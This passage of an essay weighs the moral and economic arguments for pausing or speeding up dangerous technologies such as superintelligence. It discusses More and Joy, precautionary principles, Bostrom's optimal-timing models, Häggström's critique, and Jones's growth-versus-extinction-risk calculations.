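More also claimed that "mere survival" is not enough. He would have opposed relinquishment even if it made people safer, because he valued knowledge and progress for their own sake, and he quoted a passage from Nietzsche in which life would rather perish than stop overcoming itself. This is a claim about what makes survival worth having, so evidence about risk can't refute it. People often accept some danger for a fuller life, as mountaineers do, but mountaineers risk mainly their own lives. A technology that could kill everyone also endangers people who would rather survive.

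His claim is also much stronger against a permanent halt than against a pause, because people who survive a pause can go back to seeking knowledge.

### The charge that Joy reasons like Pascal

More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even without evidence, because believers give up little and might gain an infinite reward, while disbelievers might face endless punishment. More accepted that relinquishment would be right if it greatly reduced the danger and meant giving up little. But he thought that Joy, like Pascal, "loads the dice" in favor of his conclusion.

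Pascal's argument has a well-known flaw. An infinite reward outweighs any cost, however unlikely the reward is, so a swindler could use the same reasoning to demand anything. Joy's argument doesn't have this flaw, because the loss he feared was huge but finite, and he quoted a 30 percent estimate of its probability. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely. More himself agreed that nanotechnology and runaway artificial intelligence were dangerous.

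More had a better case about costs. Joy described the cures the new technologies might bring but never estimated how many sick people a halt would leave untreated. Pascal's wager ignores the possibility that a different god might punish believers. Joy's argument has a similar gap, because a halt could itself cause a disaster by leaving people without a defence.

More's most important premise, which had little to do with Pascal, was that global relinquishment had practically zero chance of succeeding. If so, relinquishment would achieve nothing, however great the danger. Otherwise, he needed to weigh the danger against the harm delay would cause, and he gave no figures for that either.

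Joy answered the promise of longer lives by writing that people should not pursue near immortality without considering "the commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". A person can therefore regret every death from ageing and still think that trying to prevent those deaths would cause more deaths than it prevented. Joy also borrowed a list of four utopias (eternity, liberty, equality and fraternity) from the French writer Jacques Attali, and preferred fraternity, in which people find happiness in the happiness of others.

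Joy never said how much extra risk would be too much, but counting lives gives a rough answer. Suppose that a technology would prevent every death, an assumption generous to More. A year's delay would then lead to about 62 million preventable deaths, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The delay would save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. For a two-week pause, like OpenAI's in August 2026, the threshold is about 0.03 points. If the technology would save only a million lives a year, a year's delay would have to cut the risk by little more than 0.01 points. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a 2026 paper on AI laboratories, uses a similar test, comparing the protection that an extra month provides with the exposure it adds.

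### Who has to supply the evidence

Governments rarely have reliable figures for this comparison, so they need a rule about what to do without them. The best known is the precautionary principle, which has weaker and stronger versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity.

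More answered with the proactionary principle in 2004. It treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable and puts the burden of proof on people who want to restrict it. They must count the opportunities a restriction would destroy as well as the harm it would prevent. They should consider a restriction only if the harm is severe and reasonably probable, and the restriction should be proportionate to the harm.

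More's rule relies on a belief in trial and error. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so requiring proof of safety in advance stops them from learning. In aviation, for example, after two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, investigators traced the crashes to metal fatigue, and engineers built safer aircraft as a result.

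Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that nobody can learn this way from a disaster that kills everyone. The proactionary principle handles such cases badly. It ranks immediate threats above distant ones and more certain threats above less certain ones, which would put an invention like Bostrom's black ball near the bottom until somebody made it. But it also ranks irreversible harm above temporary harm, which would move the invention up.

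The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including precautions, because a ban can do harm too. If both selling a vaccine and delaying it required proof of safety, neither would be allowed. Sunstein preferred a narrower rule for catastrophes.

It makes sense for the burden of proof to depend on whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who wants to make a pathogen more contagious should have to show that the work is safe enough, while someone who wants to ban golden rice should have to show that the rice is dangerous. Applying this rule still requires some foresight, which the Australian mousepox researchers lacked.

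### Counting people who do not exist yet

The answer changes greatly if future people count. Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) starts from total utilitarianism, which seems to favour speed. A total utilitarian adds up the well-being of everyone who will ever live, and so counts a happy life that is never lived as a loss. Bostrom estimated that if people could settle the nearby galaxies and run human minds on computers, each century of delay would prevent about 10^38 lives.

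But he concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would waste only a tiny share of the possible future, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is one-hundredth of a future that could last more than a billion years.

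This assumes that waiting is almost safe. If the world runs a state risk of 0.1 percent a year, ten years of waiting cancel the one-percentage-point gain expected from the delay. The essay is therefore a strong argument for choosing safety over speed, but it doesn't justify a very long wait in a dangerous world. It also counts against stopping for good, because a permanent halt would give up nearly all of the future that Bostrom wanted to protect.

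The essay has been influential, and *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, which opposes its conclusion, calls it the intellectual foundation of the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from ordinary policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström recalls Bostrom's claim, from a 2013 paper on existential risk, that reducing the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million human lives. That requires at least 10^16 future lives. By this reasoning, a reduction in risk too small to measure would justify almost any sacrifice. Pascal's wager is a fairer comparison for this reasoning than for Joy's. Häggström, who is himself very worried about extinction, wrote in 2016 that he felt extremely uneasy about politicians taking the claim literally.

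### Counting only people now alive

Bostrom noted in 2003 that people who care only about the present generation should value speed as well as safety, because that generation has to live long enough to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when to launch a superintelligence if only the interests of people now alive count, a stance philosophers call person-affecting. He thinks humanity is like a patient with a fatal heart disease who has to decide whether to have a risky operation, and he rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

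His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. It has three inputs:

- Without superintelligence, the average person has 40 years left. Bostrom subtracts the median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73 and rounds the result.
- After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate people live for about 1,400 years on average.
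- The launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once.

Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The threshold is so high because people would be risking 40 years of life for a chance at 1,400, which is 35 times as long. At a 97 percent risk, the average person can expect 3 percent of 1,400 years, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 they would be risking. But 42 years is not a typical outcome, because there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies immediately and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for centuries.

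The general formula allows for differences in the quality of life. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after, launching helps when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

Other assumptions lower the threshold considerably. The first two rows of the table are Bostrom's cases, and the others come from applying the main settings of his fuller models to the same choice between now and never.

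| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life after success | 97% |
| 60 years of life after success | 33% |
| 1,400 years, with later years discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| The same, and life is twice as good after success | 72% |
| The same again, and each extra year is worth less than the one before | 61% |

Discounting lowers the threshold so much because most of the 1,400 years are far in the future. A 3 percent annual discount rate makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. The right rate is hard to determine. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) shows that a risk of extinction gives people a reason to discount the future, just as their own mortality does, and concludes that acknowledging the danger can weaken the incentive to prevent it.

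### What changes when waiting is possible

Most people think there are options between building superintelligence now and never building it. In Bostrom's fuller models, waiting gives safety work time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. The table shows the best delays that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* reports, assuming a 3 percent discount rate and no improvement in the quality of life.

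| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 29 years | 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 7.5 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

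Waits are longest when the risk is high and safety work is slow. Fast work requires only a short wait, and if the work is very slow, waiting often isn't worth the deaths. For example, when the risk is 20 percent and a year's work removes one-hundredth of it, waiting a year lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, while 2.5 percent of the people in the model die. If life after success is twice as good, the waits get shorter, and the 11-year wait in the table falls to less than 7 years.

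Bostrom also thinks safety work will go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore divides the wait into a period before anyone can build such a system and a pause between building it and releasing it. Researchers learn a great deal in the first weeks or months of the pause, and progress stays fast for about a year before slowing. He sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach the pause sooner.

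Another version of the model adds safety tests. Nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its actual risk. Repeated failures are a good reason to keep waiting. But a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone would pass four out of five tests on average, so a pass is weak evidence that it is safe.

Bostrom's basic model overstates the harm of short delays. It gives everyone a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, because that produces an average of 40 more years of life. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 percent of the population a year, since most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year and nobody discounts the future, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to about 19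 percent. With today's death rate, the same formula gives about 6 percent. This threshold would rise as the present population aged, but a decade's delay would still cause far fewer deaths than the model implies.

Waiting also harms some people much more than others. In a rich country, an 80-year-old has a 5 or 6 percent chance of dying within a year, while a healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1 percent chance. A year's delay that cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point would help the 20-year-old but hurt the 80-year-old. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. A government that gives extra weight to the worst-off would therefore have a reason to launch sooner. This assumes that the worst-off would receive the benefits, and Bostrom does not address how countries and individuals would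 share them.

Better medicine could make a longer delay the better choice. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years, even without superintelligence. They could then wait 50 years to launch superintelligence more safely, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at present rates.

He says his results don't support any particular policy by themselves, partly because a real pause can go wrong. An exemption for national security could move the work to the military. Hardware could keep improving during the pause, causing AI to advance suddenly when the pause ends. He is most attracted to a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. He notes that no developer currently leads by more than a few months.

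### The replies to Bostrom

Häggström found the paper shocking coming from Bostrom, who had done so much to draw attention to extinction. He acknowledged that Bostrom plainly limits the analysis to existing people. But he called this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which a writer advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argued that readers will remember the claim that humanity should hurry, while Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies.

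Bostrom conceded in an online discussion of the paper that people may well quote it this way. He said the person-affecting view was not the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible view. He had planned a companion analysis of how to minimise existential risk, but he put it off and said it might never appear. Its absence strengthens Häggström's complaint. The surgery comparison in the paper's summary is much more memorable than the moral assumption behind it.

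Häggström also doubted the model's assumptions about what people want. He thought most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offered no survey, but one of Bostrom's examples supports him. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. He allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. Yet with the middle value he uses for this decline, a person in the model would still take the bet if the chance of death were just under 40 percent. Most people would surely refuse that too, so the model probably still understates their caution.

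The omission of consent angered Häggström most. He wanted at least a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone built superintelligence, though he thought requiring unanimity would go too far. Bostrom answered a similar objection from another reader by saying that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a patient who chooses surgery risks one life, while a company that launched a superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. People who are dying could reply that they never agreed to wait, either, but a vote would at least let both groups be heard.

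Another reader noticed that the simplest model doesn't distinguish between a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 97 percent of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first option worse, because the survivors in the second could have children and rebuild. Yet nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous. Bostrom replied that the model shows only what raises life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Those are good reasons to reject the second option, but they don't make the first one attractive.

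Even a little concern for future people changes the results. Suppose the risk of launching now is 50 percent and safety work removes 5 percent of the remaining risk each year. In the basic model, the best choice for existing people is to launch after about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 percent. That gives them a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they gave up a tenth of those years for their descendants, they could wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16 percent.

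Bostrom thinks governments care much less about distant generations than his critics suppose, and he points out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on preventing climate change. He is probably right about the spending, but his model fits only governments that don't mind whether there are any future people, which is very different from caring less about them.

Other critics objected that ordinary medical research might slow ageing within a few decades, without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. He includes a variation of his model in which the death rate falls, but does not estimate how likely that is, so his main results do not account for the possibility.

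### How much growth is worth the risk

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) applies a similar calculation to money. In his main example, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of extinction each year people use it. People choose how long to use it before switching it off for good. Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption.

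At first, people value a year of life at six times a year's consumption, so a 1 percent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption. Another year of AI adds 10 percent, so it is worth the risk. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, though, people value safety more as they get richer. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

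How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same measure. The table follows from Jones's assumptions.

| γ | How long to run the AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 1.5 | 8 years | 2.3 times | 8% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
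| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

The acceptable gamble changes enormously over the range of γ that economists consider reasonable. When γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, so people keep wanting more, but when it is above 1, well-being has a ceiling however high income rises. The assumption that people can end the danger by switching the AI off is doubtful, since somebody else could switch it on again.

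People tolerate much more risk if the AI also makes them live longer, as Bostrom notes in his summary of Jones's work. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to about 14 percent in a single gamble that would make everyone limitlessly rich at once. If success also doubled their lifespans, they should accept up to 57 percent. Extra years lose their value much more slowly than extra money, so More's argument is more persuasive for research on ageing than for economic growth.

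Poorer people also have more reason to gamble. With γ at 2, the person in Jones's example should want to run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent risk of extinction, while someone who consumes half as much should want to run it for about 11 years and accept an 11 percent risk. But they can't choose different levels of risk, because extinction would kill them both.
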